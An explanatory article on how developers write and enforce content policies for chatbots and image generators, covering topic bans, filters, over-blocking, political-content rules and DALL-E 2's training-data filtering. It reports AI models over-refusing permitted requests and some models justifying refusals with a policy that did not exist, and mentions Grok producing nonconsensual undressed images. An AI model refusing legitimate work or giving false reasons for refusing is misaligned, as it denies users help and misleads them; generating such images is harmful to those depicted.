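# Content policies for chatbots and image generators: how developers restrict topics, enforce the limits and decide who sets them

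## What content policies are and how three systems of 2022 used them

A content policy is a developer's published rules on what people may not use its chatbot or image generator to produce. Developers also call these documents usage policies, acceptable use policies or community guidelines, and some put the rules in their terms of service or in the licence that comes with a downloadable model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions across them. All 30 forbid illegal content, but their other prohibitions differ a good deal.

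Most prohibitions depend on what the content does, such as harassing or deceiving someone. A topic restriction is cruder because it keeps a system from producing any content on a subject, whatever it says. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot had one on elections. According to *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of chatbots and elections, Microsoft appears to have added a separate layer in May 2024 that blocked election prompts and returned a stock notice that the chatbot could not respond to the topic. Such a restriction appears to block a pupil's question about how voting works as well as a forged notice about polling dates.

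### Three systems from 2022

DALL-E 2 is an image generator from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of trusted users, then admitted up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, as Jang announced for the company, and opened a beta in July 2022. Its policy banned violent, adult and political content, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page. On 12 May 2026, OpenAI withdrew the model from its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed gpt-image-2 among the replacements. OpenAI will shut down gpt-image-2 in February 2027 in favour of the GPT-Image-2.6 models, which were released on 4 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

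Midjourney, from a small San Francisco company of the same name, also makes images from text and dates from 2022. Its *Community Guidelines* require images to be "Safe For Work", which excludes nudity and gore. The guidelines list specific examples of both, including people in showers and severed limbs. The company still offers the generator and has added an editor to it.

BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot that Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened as a research demo to adults in the United States in August 2022. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the bot tried to change the subject when it detected a sensitive topic. Meta also released the model itself, and ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3* page offers two smaller versions for download and the largest on request. By May 2024, Meta had built a later chatbot for the general public, an assistant called Meta AI, into Facebook, and Fortune (2024) listed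 it as available in the United States and 13 other countries.

### Rule, mechanism and behaviour

A rule, the mechanism that enforces it and the system's behaviour are separate things, but people often say that a chatbot "has a policy" against something when they have only seen a refusal, a reply in which the model declines or avoids the user's request (the prompt). The rule is the sentence the developer publishes. The mechanism is what enforces it, such as a blocklist (words or names that cause the system to reject a prompt), a classifier (a model that scores how likely a prompt or an image is to break a rule) or training that teaches the model to refuse. The behaviour is what the system returns when someone sends a prompt.

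OpenAI enforced DALL-E 2's rule against violent images in at least two ways, by filtering violent pictures out of the training data and by screening prompts and uploaded images. These mechanisms are distinct from the rule itself, and each can fail separately. Midjourney acknowledges this distinction in its guidelines, warning that an input the system does not block is not necessarily allowed.

BlenderBot 3's behaviour fell short of what its developer intended. Within days of the launch, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the bot repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Meta AI responded that users had given feedback on 260,000 messages and flagged 0.11 percent as inappropriate. That rate is low, but it amounts to nearly 300 messages, and a handful were enough to draw press coverage.

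A model can also enforce a rule that nobody seems to have written. The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that rules on Meta's moderation decisions. For its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. Some models refused to criticise the Saudi crown prince or China's president, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders. The same models then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III. The Board could not find any such policy, and it warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

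Chatbots' behaviour also changes over time without any announcement. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to reproduce encyclopedia text on 421 social issues and records their refusals. In August 2025 it recorded a substantial rise in refusals of Israel-related text by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest a link to the war in Gaza but cannot establish one. A log of refusals can show a change but rarely its cause, because a retrained model or an adjusted filter could produce the same rise without any change to the rules.

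### How this differs from social media moderation

Much of the vocabulary of content policies comes from social media, where moderation means deciding "what stays up and what gets taken down", as Tech Policy Press puts it. The post already exists when the platform decides, so its author knows what it said, other people may have read it, and any dispute over its removal is about a specific post.

A generator's limits mostly take effect before the user receives anything. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, adds that they are harder to notice, because a chatbot usually replies with something and need not say that it left anything out. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, compared the policies of 14 text and image generators with those of online communities. They found that the lists of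 forbidden content were much alike, but that the generators' policies aimed to stop the system from making or displaying the output. They note that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US political campaigns before the 2024 election. Because those images were never made, no one can inspect them to tell which refusals were mistakes.

Only 5 of the 14 tools clearly described a way for users to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for suspended accounts rather than blocked prompts. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), an audit of image generators, found that censorship practices differed clearly between providers and were opaque throughout.

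The contrast is only partial. Some tools blur or delete an image after making it, and members of Midjourney's community can report one another's pictures. A generated image posted on another platform is also subject to that platform's rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 40 social media platforms and found that 25 mention AI-generated content in their existing moderation rules. All 25 prohibit posting such content that is illegal or endangers the community.

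In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) argues that moderation is probably much more effective for generators than for social media, because one company controls both how the content is made and how it is checked. That seems right for anything the company's filters recognise, but BlenderBot 3 showed that they can miss a lot.

### Why developers restrict content

Gao and colleagues looked for justifications in the policies and found only general statements about user safety and responsible development, so readers have to find more specific reasons in executives' remarks and the pattern of the rules.

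Developers' stated reason for restricting content is to prevent harm. Microsoft, for example, bars its Image Creator from producing content that "can inflict harm on individuals or society". Legal liability is another major reason. Klyman found that more than 40 of the 127 prohibitions concern potentially illegal content, and reads this as a sign that developers want to limit their liability. American law gives social media companies broad protection from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear whether that protection covers text generated by a company's own model. Abiri thinks this uncertainty makes companies more cautious.

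Reputation also matters, though its influence is harder to prove. Klyman notes that 26 of the 30 policies name misinformation or disinformation, while only 21 name harm to children or child sexual abuse material, and suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 30 policies forbid illegal content, which already covers child abuse imagery, so developers had less need to list it separately.

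Some reasons are plainly commercial. Midjourney says its "Safe For Work" rule is meant to keep the platform welcoming to "the broadest number of users". Its founder, David Holz, defended a ban on images of China's president by saying that access for people in China was "more important than your ability to generate satire", a remark Techdirt quotes from the Washington Post. To protect only the developer, more than half of the policies in Klyman's sample forbid customers from building a competing service.

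Another motive for topic restrictions, probably an underrated one, is to avoid the work of judging individual cases. A ban on a whole subject needs very little of the staff and judgement required to separate satire from deception. Nover reported that in 2024 Holz told users he did not want to spend all his time policing political speech, and that the company would therefore "put our foot down on it a bit".

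### Private rules as governance

These are one company's rules, yet they govern what a very large number of people can make, partly because they are contractual. Klyman describes how developers write the policy into terms of service or a licence, which makes it legally binding, and can limit or ban accounts that break it. A large corporate customer may be able to negotiate looser terms, but an individual cannot. Midjourney states openly in its guidelines that "Our decision making process is not a democracy," although it also says it takes feedback seriously.

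The other part is technical. Companies build tutoring apps, search tools and office software on top of a few large models, and a refusal trained into a model can turn up in all of them. The Oversight Board says that when a model declines to produce political criticism, the loss may spread to every product that uses the model, and users may not know. The maker of such an app may never have considered whether it should produce political criticism. No statute works quite like this, since people can usually break a law and answer for it afterwards, while a filter or a trained refusal acts before any violation occurs.

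A developer has the most control over how a model is used when it runs the model on its own servers. It has much less control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run elsewhere. Klyman notes that developers of these models have few ways to see what users do, that courts may not enforce the licences, and that further training can remove the refusals. These problems apply to the downloadable versions of BlenderBot 3. Cloud companies also distribute models from many developers under their own rules, and there is little evidence that they enforce each developer's policy separately.

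### Over-blocking and under-blocking

Any enforcement mechanism makes two kinds of mistake. Over-blocking means rejecting requests that the policy allows, and under-blocking means releasing content that the policy forbids. Engineers measure these mistakes with precision, the share of blocked requests that broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking requests that the filter caught.

Suppose users send an image generator 100 prompts, 10 of which break the rules. The filter blocks 12 prompts: 8 of the forbidden ones and 4 innocent ones. Its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67 percent, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The developer can make the filter stricter by lowering the threshold, the classifier score above which it blocks a prompt. If it then blocks all 10 forbidden prompts and 20 innocent ones, recall rises to 100 percent and precision drops to 33 percent.

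Precision is lower on real traffic because most people ask for harmless things. If only 10 prompts in 10,000 broke the rules, the original filter, with the same error rates, would catch 8 of them and block about 444 innocent prompts. Fewer than 2 in every 100 blocked prompts would actually break the rules.

OpenAI favoured recall in DALL-E 2's filter. It wrote in a help page, *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, that it had built the filter "to err on the side of caution" and that the filter would occasionally flag innocent prompts. One contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations* reported a rejection for "Vestal virgins shopping for clocks at a flea market" and could only guess that the word "virgin" had caused it. OpenAI said it was making the filters more accurate to leave room for creative expression. Developers still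 have a stronger incentive to prevent under-blocking, because it draws newspaper coverage, as it did for Meta, while over-blocking draws forum complaints.

Precision and recall measure how well a filter follows the rule as written, not whether the rule is a good one. If a policy forbids all political images, a filter that blocks every political image, including harmless cartoons, and nothing else has perfect precision and recall. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) describes a February 2024 assessment of six leading systems, which found that excessively broad and vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech. A better classifier would not have fixed this, because the problem was the wording of the rules. By April 2025, some of the models had become more open.

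## Writing the rules: what to forbid and how precisely

The drafter of a content policy has to decide what each rule covers before deciding how strict to make it. A rule can cover a subject, how someone treats that subject, how someone uses the result, or who is depicted. DALL-E 2's policy mixed all four. *DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide* (rendo1 and luc, 2022), written by two fans of the system, reproduces the policy's categories for other users.

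### What a rule attaches to

DALL-E 2's political category covered "politicians, ballot-boxes, protests" and anything else that might influence the political process. It applied regardless of how the subject was portrayed, so a flattering portrait of a mayor broke the rule just as a smear did. The health category was equally broad, covering "the treatment, prevention, diagnosis, or transmission of diseases", so a school poster about washing hands would have broken it.

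Rules about manner allow a subject but forbid certain ways of treating it. DALL-E 2's policy barred users from making images "mocking, threatening, or bullying an individual". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates "the insulting of others", along with harassment and abuse. Applying such rules takes judgement, and they restrict comedy especially, since caricature consists largely of mockery and insult.

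A rule about how people use an output can be narrowly written and still be hard to enforce when the prompt arrives, because the developer usually sees only the request. The same drawing of a candidate can end up in a school essay or an attack advert. The developer mostly has to infer the use from patterns, such as hundreds of near-identical messages from one account.

Developers that restrict images of real people have to decide whom to protect. When OpenAI let ChatGPT draw adult public figures in March 2025, it did not want to judge who was "important enough" to count as one, according to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) by Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour. It created an opt-out list open to anyone its models could depict. The list treats everyone alike, but people have to know it exists and ask to be added. Heads of state can also use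 it to stop satire as easily as private citizens can use it to stop harassment.

One sentence can combine several of these. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule protects a person only against a particular effect, so it is much narrower than a ban on real faces.

### Political content since 2022

Klyman studied the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Nineteen were American, 12 released their main model's weights openly, and 20 made language models. Klyman read each policy line by line, compiled a list of 127 prohibitions from the policies' own wording, and marked a developer as having a prohibition only if its text was nearly identical to the category. Nine startups explicitly banned political content: Anthropic, Character.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Midjourney, OpenAI, Perplexity, Stability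 AI and Twelve Labs. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such ban. Klyman's category covers campaigning, lobbying and other attempts to influence politics, so it counts bans on a use together with bans on a subject.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) made a smaller, later comparison in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, using terms collected in November 2025 from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They found rules about democratic processes only at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They write that terms typically become stricter over time, but OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their rules on politics.

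OpenAI has loosened its rules considerably since DALL-E 2, when it banned the whole subject. According to OpenAI, that system also used technical measures to prevent photorealistic faces of real people, including public figures. In February 2023 the company merged its content policy with its rules for software developers. In March 2025 it released a new image generator inside ChatGPT. Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) quotes the accompanying report on risks and safeguards: "we are not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures". It also quotes Jang, who described the change as a shift away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm.

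The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in force since 20 November 2026 forbids "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" (discouraging people from voting). A November 2025 copy has the same wording. A separate help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, narrows this apparent ban on all campaign help to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. People may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver or to brainstorm slogans, but not to produce campaign emails, personalised adverts or a chatbot for voters, even if a human reviews each message before it goes out. OpenAI says it restricts these uses to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

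The help page makes the rule much clearer, but it gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer in Klyman's sample, did set a number in its guidelines, which forbade automatic posting of generated text wherever more than 100 people might see it. Any such number is arbitrary, but users can tell whether they have exceeded it.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, changed its approach more abruptly. In *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), it said it had "consistently prohibited" political lobbying and campaigning. A year later it dropped the blanket ban, explaining in *Usage policy update* (2025) that users had complained the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. By April 2026 it was treating requests to create campaign content as legitimate in its own tests, according to *Election safeguards update*.

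Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It forbids automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin, false information about candidates or voting, and deception meant to suppress turnout. Anthropic also announced a ban on voter targeting in 2025, but the policy's section on democratic processes now has no item on it. Going by the wording alone, a campaign could use Claude to write truthful bulk emails for a candidate if it did not hide that a machine wrote them, whereas OpenAI forbids such emails even when they are honest.

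xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). They contain no rule on political content.

| Developer | Political rule in April 2024, from Klyman | Political rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ban on political content | Ban on deception, disruption and voter suppression |
| Google | No ban | Ban on misleading claims about democratic processes, if meant to deceive |
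| Midjourney | Ban on political content | Ban on images for campaigns or to influence an election |
| OpenAI | Ban on political content | Ban on campaign messaging at scale, lobbying and election interference |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | No use policy for its model Grok-1 | No political rule |

### Lists and catch-all clauses

Developers differ just as much in how much they spell out. In Klyman's count, Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 prohibitions and OpenAI's 46, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed 6. A short list can still forbid a lot if it bans anything illegal. Klyman calls such clauses catch-all prohibitions and argues they make a policy "more malleable and comprehensive", since the law they refer to can change while the policy stays the same.

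Davidson and colleagues began with Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, and compared the other companies' clauses with them. Anthropic had rules in all 15 of their broad categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. These scores favour Anthropic and OpenAI, because the researchers drew the categories from those two companies' terms. The coding is also disputable. For example, Google gets no credit for protecting computer systems, although its policy bans malware and damage to other people's infrastructure.

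Midjourney has a long list of rules and several catch-alls. Its guidelines forbid prompts that are "inherently disrespectful, aggressive, or otherwise abusive". They also let the company act against users who violate "the spirit of these guidelines", even when no rule explicitly forbids what they did. SpaceXSI's catch-all is an instruction to "be a good human".

There is a reasonable case for catch-all rules, because nobody can list every abuse in advance and a precise list shows people what it leaves out. Midjourney's definition of gore includes blood, so a user might ask for a man lying in a pool of red paint instead. Midjourney also bans "visually shocking or disturbing content", which covers the paint. Catch-alls suit a small company too, because it can respond to new tricks without rewriting its policy each time.

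Grok is a real example of a gap in the rules. Around the start of 2026, users were giving it photographs of women and asking it to undress them. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 20,000 such images since 25 December 2025, some of them of children. xAI's terms protected children, but the researchers found nothing in them specifically about intimate images of adults made without consent. The terms relied instead on a general duty to obey the law. The current policy explicitly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons". The missing rule was probably not the main failure, though, because users made images of children despite the existing rule protecting them.

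The objection to vague rules is that users cannot predict how they will be applied. One moderator may see a picture of a bishop on a skateboard as affectionate and another may see it as "inherently disrespectful", and neither can use the wording to show that the other is wrong. Davidson and colleagues describe researchers who have to "guess, fill in the blanks" and hope that the company reads its terms the same way.

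Mozilla Foundation's *Computer Says No* describes asking DALL-E 2 to picture its own "feelings for environmental degradation". The system replied that the request might not follow the content policy. That policy opened by forbidding images "that are not G-rated or that could cause harm", G being the American film rating for all ages. Almost anything "could cause harm", so the writer could not work out from the policy what to change.

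Vague rules also let a company favour some users over others without breaking those rules. Baidu and DeepSeek forbid content "damaging the honor and interests of the state", a phrase they took from Chinese regulation. Whoever enforces this rule can apply it to nearly any criticism.

The objection to vague rules seems stronger when they lead to punishment than when they only block an image. A user loses little when one picture is blocked, but closing an account for breaking an unwritten rule is hard to defend. Anthropic distinguishes the two by stating that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Midjourney's clause on the spirit of its guidelines makes no such distinction, and any violation can lead to a ban. OpenAI reserves a broad right to withhold access but offers an appeal.

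A drafter could use a catch-all rule only to block content, and add each new abuse to the list of forbidden uses before punishing anyone for it. OpenAI's campaigning page is a good model for the list because it gives a general definition and then examples of both permitted and forbidden uses. The examples, especially the borderline ones, clarify the rule more than the definition does.

### Exceptions for news, art, medicine, education and satire

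A precise rule can still forbid valuable work. Google's policy ends by stating that the company "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said the exceptions also cover journalism, but the policy does not use that word, so a reporter has to rely on "documentary" or on public benefit. The larger weakness is that "may" leaves exceptions to Google's discretion. Users are not entitled to one, and the policy sets out no way to apply.

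Anthropic writes its exceptions into particular rules. Its ban on impersonation "does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", its surveillance rules allow for journalism, and its computer security rules allow authorised research. Users can rely on these exceptions without asking anyone, but each applies only to its own rule. A separate rule forbids using Claude to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" individuals, with no exception for satire. A clearly labelled parody of a minister would comply with the impersonation rule but might still break the second.

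OpenAI grants exceptions case by case to approved partners, sometimes with written terms. That may suit a government agency with lawyers, but it doesn't help a cartoonist who needs an image the same day. OpenAI's usage policies do not mention satire, art or news, although Jang has acknowledged that the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can blur. The closest thing to an exception is in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Since October 2026, ChatGPT has turned requests for pictures of election interference into cartoon-like illustrations, which OpenAI says "preserves room for illustrations and social commentary".

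Midjourney's guidelines contain no exceptions. The gore rule, which also covers mutilated bodies and "pestilence", therefore forbids a surgical diagram, a picture of a bombed street for a news story and a painting of the Black Death.

In medicine, an exception can depend on what the system is doing. DALL-E 2's policy excluded the subject, whereas Anthropic lets anyone use Claude to explain how a disease or treatment works. If a business uses Claude to diagnose a patient or recommend a dose, where a mistake could injure someone, a qualified person must review the advice and the patient must know that AI was involved.

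These provisions often leave it unclear whether academic research is allowed. Anthropic bans systems that infer people's emotions "except for medical or safety reasons", an exception that doesn't seem to cover a psychologist studying the mood of social media posts. Psychologists also deceive volunteers in some experiments, and Davidson and colleagues point out that rules against deceptive techniques make no clear exception for this. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

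Dishonest users can claim any exception, and a developer can rarely check whether someone is really a teacher or a satirist. Anthropic's requirement that parody be "clearly disclosed" is a sensible answer, because a moderator can look for the disclosure in the output without judging the user's motives.

### The Article 19 test

Human rights law has a method for judging restrictions on speech, and some critics apply it to content policies. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions:

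- **Legality:** the rule is public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim:** it protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction is needed for that aim, and no milder measure would achieve it.

DALL-E 2's political rule does fairly well on legality, since most people understand terms such as ballot box. It also has a legitimate aim, which is to protect elections from fake images. But it fails on necessity, because a ban on deceptive images would serve the same aim and still allow a classroom illustration of how voting works. Midjourney's clause on the spirit of its guidelines fails the earlier test of legality. Fixing a vague rule by naming whole subjects therefore solves the legality problem but creates a necessity problem.

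*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024), the assessment of six systems mentioned earlier, applied the test to the policies of chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, as they stood on 8 January 2024. It examined the rules on misinformation, disinformation and hate speech, and concluded that none of the companies met the standard. No company clearly defined disinformation and set out the harm it was trying to prevent, and none specified exactly which groups its hate speech rules protected.

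They assessed proportionality only for hate speech, using the Rabat Plan of Action, international guidance that lists six factors for deciding when speech amounts to incitement. One factor is how widely the speech spreads. A chatbot's reply goes to one person, so reach should matter less than it does on social media, yet the chatbots' hate speech rules appeared stricter.

The treaty binds states and does not apply directly to companies. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept this, and add that companies have their own freedom of expression and business interests. They use the test anyway because it is global and relatively robust, and because experts had already applied it to other digital companies. The test also has an advantage for a service that operates in dozens of countries, because it is not any one country's law.

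The test suits some products better than others. A drawing app for small children can ban politics and blood without wronging anybody, because its users can easily make such pictures elsewhere. That argument is weaker for a general assistant that people use for schoolwork, office work and news.

### One satirical picture under four policies

Suppose a user asks for an ink cartoon of a named, serving president as a baby in a high chair, throwing medals at his generals. The user plans to post it once, labelled as satire.

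Midjourney's guidelines almost certainly forbid the cartoon. They ban "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", and the president's supporters would find it offensive. It is also deliberately disrespectful. A moderator might let it pass, but the user could not point to any wording that protects it.

OpenAI's current wording appears to allow an ink drawing of the president as a giant baby. Nobody could mistake the drawing for a record of a real event, so it does not "confuse authenticity", and a single post is not campaign messaging at scale. The policy bans harassment and defamation but no longer mentions mocking. In 2022 the same request would have broken DALL-E 2's rules against showing politicians and mocking individuals. The president could still block such requests by joining the opt-out list, if OpenAI applies the list to cartoons.

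Google's policy bans impersonation only when someone does it "in order to deceive", and the cartoonist isn't trying to deceive anyone. But the policy also bans content that facilitates "the insulting of others", and the cartoon is an insult. Read literally, the policy forbids the cartoon unless Google makes an artistic exception.

SpaceXSI has no rule against insults, but it forbids depicting a person "in a defamatory manner or portraying them in a false light". In American privacy law, "false light" means publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone. The cartoon is probably safe under that definition, because no reasonable viewer would take it as a factual claim. But the policy does not define the term, so a moderator without legal training could easily decide that showing the president as a baby portrays him falsely.

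Now suppose the user asks for a photorealistic picture of the president asleep at a military funeral, which never happened. OpenAI's rule forbids this picture, and the company's September 2026 safety report, *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, treats convincing political deepfakes as violations. SpaceXSI's false light rule fits this picture much better than it fits the cartoon. Google's policy still depends on whether the user means to deceive, and a satirical label would be evidence that they don't. Midjourney's guidelines forbid both this picture and the cartoon, although only this picture could mislead voters.

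A drafter could separate the two by forbidding realistic images of a real person that viewers might mistake for a record of an actual event, unless that person has agreed. This rule would permit the baby and forbid the funeral, and moderators would mostly argue about how realistic an image looks. It would not protect a schoolgirl from a cruel cartoon by her classmates, so the policy would need a separate rule against harassing private individuals.

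## Removing material from the training data

A developer can enforce part of its content policy before training a model, by leaving material out of the training data. A chatbot or image generator trained on few examples of a subject usually depicts it badly. This happened by accident in late 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the company Stability AI offers for download. Users of version 2.0 found that they could no longer imitate the style of Greg Rutkowski, a popular choice among them, by adding the game artist's name to their prompts. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company had not deleted Rutkowski's work. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, explained that it had replaced the component that matches words to pictures, and that the new component's training data contained fewer artists and celebrities than the old one's.

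Developers can create the same kind of gap deliberately by deleting material before training. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 2 and described the work in unusual detail.

### How OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's images

DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, too many to check by hand. OpenAI trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content, and deleted the images they flagged. It filtered only those two categories, so it had to enforce its bans on politics and mockery in other ways.

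The team began by specifying what each category covered, because the people labelling images might otherwise disagree about whether, say, a Renaissance nude counts as sexual. It then gathered a few hundred examples for each category, some that belonged in it and some that didn't.

A classifier trained on only a few hundred examples is weak, and labelling more images at random would improve it slowly, because most would be obviously harmless. OpenAI instead used active learning, which means labelling the images most likely to improve the classifier. To reduce false alarms, it had people label the images that the classifier flagged. It set the threshold for flagging low enough to catch nearly every violent or sexual image, along with a great many innocent ones. Because most of the flagged images were innocent, the labels mainly corrected false alarms, and the labellers saw fewer disturbing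 pictures.

That procedure cannot reveal what the classifier misses, because nobody looks at the images it passes. To find the misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each time holding back a different part of the labelled images as a test. It noted which known violations the classifier tended to pass as harmless, then searched the unlabelled collection for the most similar pictures and had people label those too. If the classifier kept missing pencil drawings of nudes, for example, the search would turn up more pencil drawings. The active learning step took minutes rather than the hours or days it might otherwise have taken.

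Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers over the whole dataset, with the threshold set to catch more of the unwanted material even if that meant removing more acceptable material too. It reasoned that teaching the model something new later, by fine-tuning it on extra data, would be much easier than making it "forget something that it has already learned".

Later evidence supports both halves of this argument. Stability AI's filter for adult content "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Within weeks the company loosened the filter, fine-tuned the model on the larger dataset and released a version that drew people better. Making a trained model forget has worked less well. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) tested methods for erasing a concept, such as guns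 or Van Gogh's style, from a finished image model. One method suppressed its targets strongly at first but lost much of its effect once the researchers fine-tuned the model. The researchers' own method held up better, so forgetting may be getting easier.

With the cautious threshold, the filter removed roughly 5 percent of OpenAI's dataset, or at least ten million images, most of which did not violate the content policy. Losing them probably did little harm to the general quality of the model's pictures. In a separate step, OpenAI removed almost a quarter of the dataset as near-duplicates, and human judges slightly preferred the resulting model. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data affects unsafe images, also found that filtering did not reduce quality. The more serious problem was that the images the filter removed were not a random sample.

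### How the filter removed women

OpenAI tested its filters by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. As intended, the filtered copy produced graphic and explicit material less often, but it also drew fewer women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost exclusively men.

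OpenAI suggested two reasons why its filter removed more pictures of women than of men. Pictures of women on the internet may be sexualised more often, so even an accurate filter would remove more of them. The classifiers may also have been biased, flagging a woman where they would have passed a man in a similar picture.

Every image had a caption, so OpenAI could measure the filter's effect by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent and "man" 6 percent less. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50 percent to about 48. That change seems too small to explain the loss of nearly every woman from pictures of chief executives. Perhaps the filter removed a much larger share of some kinds of portrait than of others, or the model exaggerated a slight imbalance,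 but counts of single words are not enough to determine which.

The same problem occurs with text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared methods of filtering harmful text out of training data and found that all the word lists and classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

Developers can reduce a filter's bias against images of women by making the filter narrower. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for subcategories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The change gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the bias.

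### Correcting the balance with weights

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI kept the strict filter and changed how much each remaining image counted in training. In its example, a filter removes half of 100 cat pictures and three quarters of 100 dog pictures. A model trained on the remaining 50 cats and 25 dogs will draw too many cats. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on each image. Doubling the loss on every dog picture has the same effect as showing the model each one twice, which restores the balance.

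With real data, nobody can list every group that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. If a kind of image is relatively scarce in the filtered set, the classifier will lean towards "unfiltered" when it meets one. OpenAI turned that probability into a weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

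If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of being unfiltered, the probability of its being filtered is 0.2, and the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images like this are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each survivor counts four times. The formula gives the right answer for the cats and dogs too:

| | Before filtering | After filtering | Probability of "unfiltered" | Weight | Number × weight |
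|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 100 | 50 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| Dogs | 100 | 25 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 37.5 |

Each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple, so it picked up broad categories of image. A classifier that could identify exactly which images the filter deletes would give every remaining image the same weight, because they all passed the filter, and the weighting would have no effect.

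After reweighting, the frequency of "woman" was down 1 percent instead of 14 percent, and "man" was up 1 percent instead of down 6 percent. (OpenAI's post switches the order of the two words for the new figures, but the old figures beside them show which is which.) The fine-tuned model's pictures also came much closer to those of the unfiltered model on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias.

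Reweighting does not restore the deleted pictures. Counting 25 dog pictures twice still gives less variety than the original 100. The method also aims only to match the unfiltered data, which was already skewed towards male chief executives. OpenAI addressed that older bias with a separate technique, applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified no race or gender.

### What filtering can and cannot restrict

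Filtering suits material that looks distinctive. Nudity is usually visible in the picture, so a classifier can find it, and a model trained without it has few examples to learn from. *No Safe Dose* found that raising the share of unsafe images in the training data made a generator produce more unsafe material, but the generator still produced some after strict filtering. The increase appeared only with prompts written to provoke unsafe images, and was negligible for ordinary users.

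Removing training data works much less well for political satire. A model can learn the president's face from news photographs, and babies and medals from ordinary pictures, then combine them when a user asks for a cartoon of the president as a baby throwing medals. Deleting every satirical cartoon from the data would leave those photographs and pictures in place. A developer could remove every picture of the president, but then the generator could not illustrate a pupil's report on the election either.

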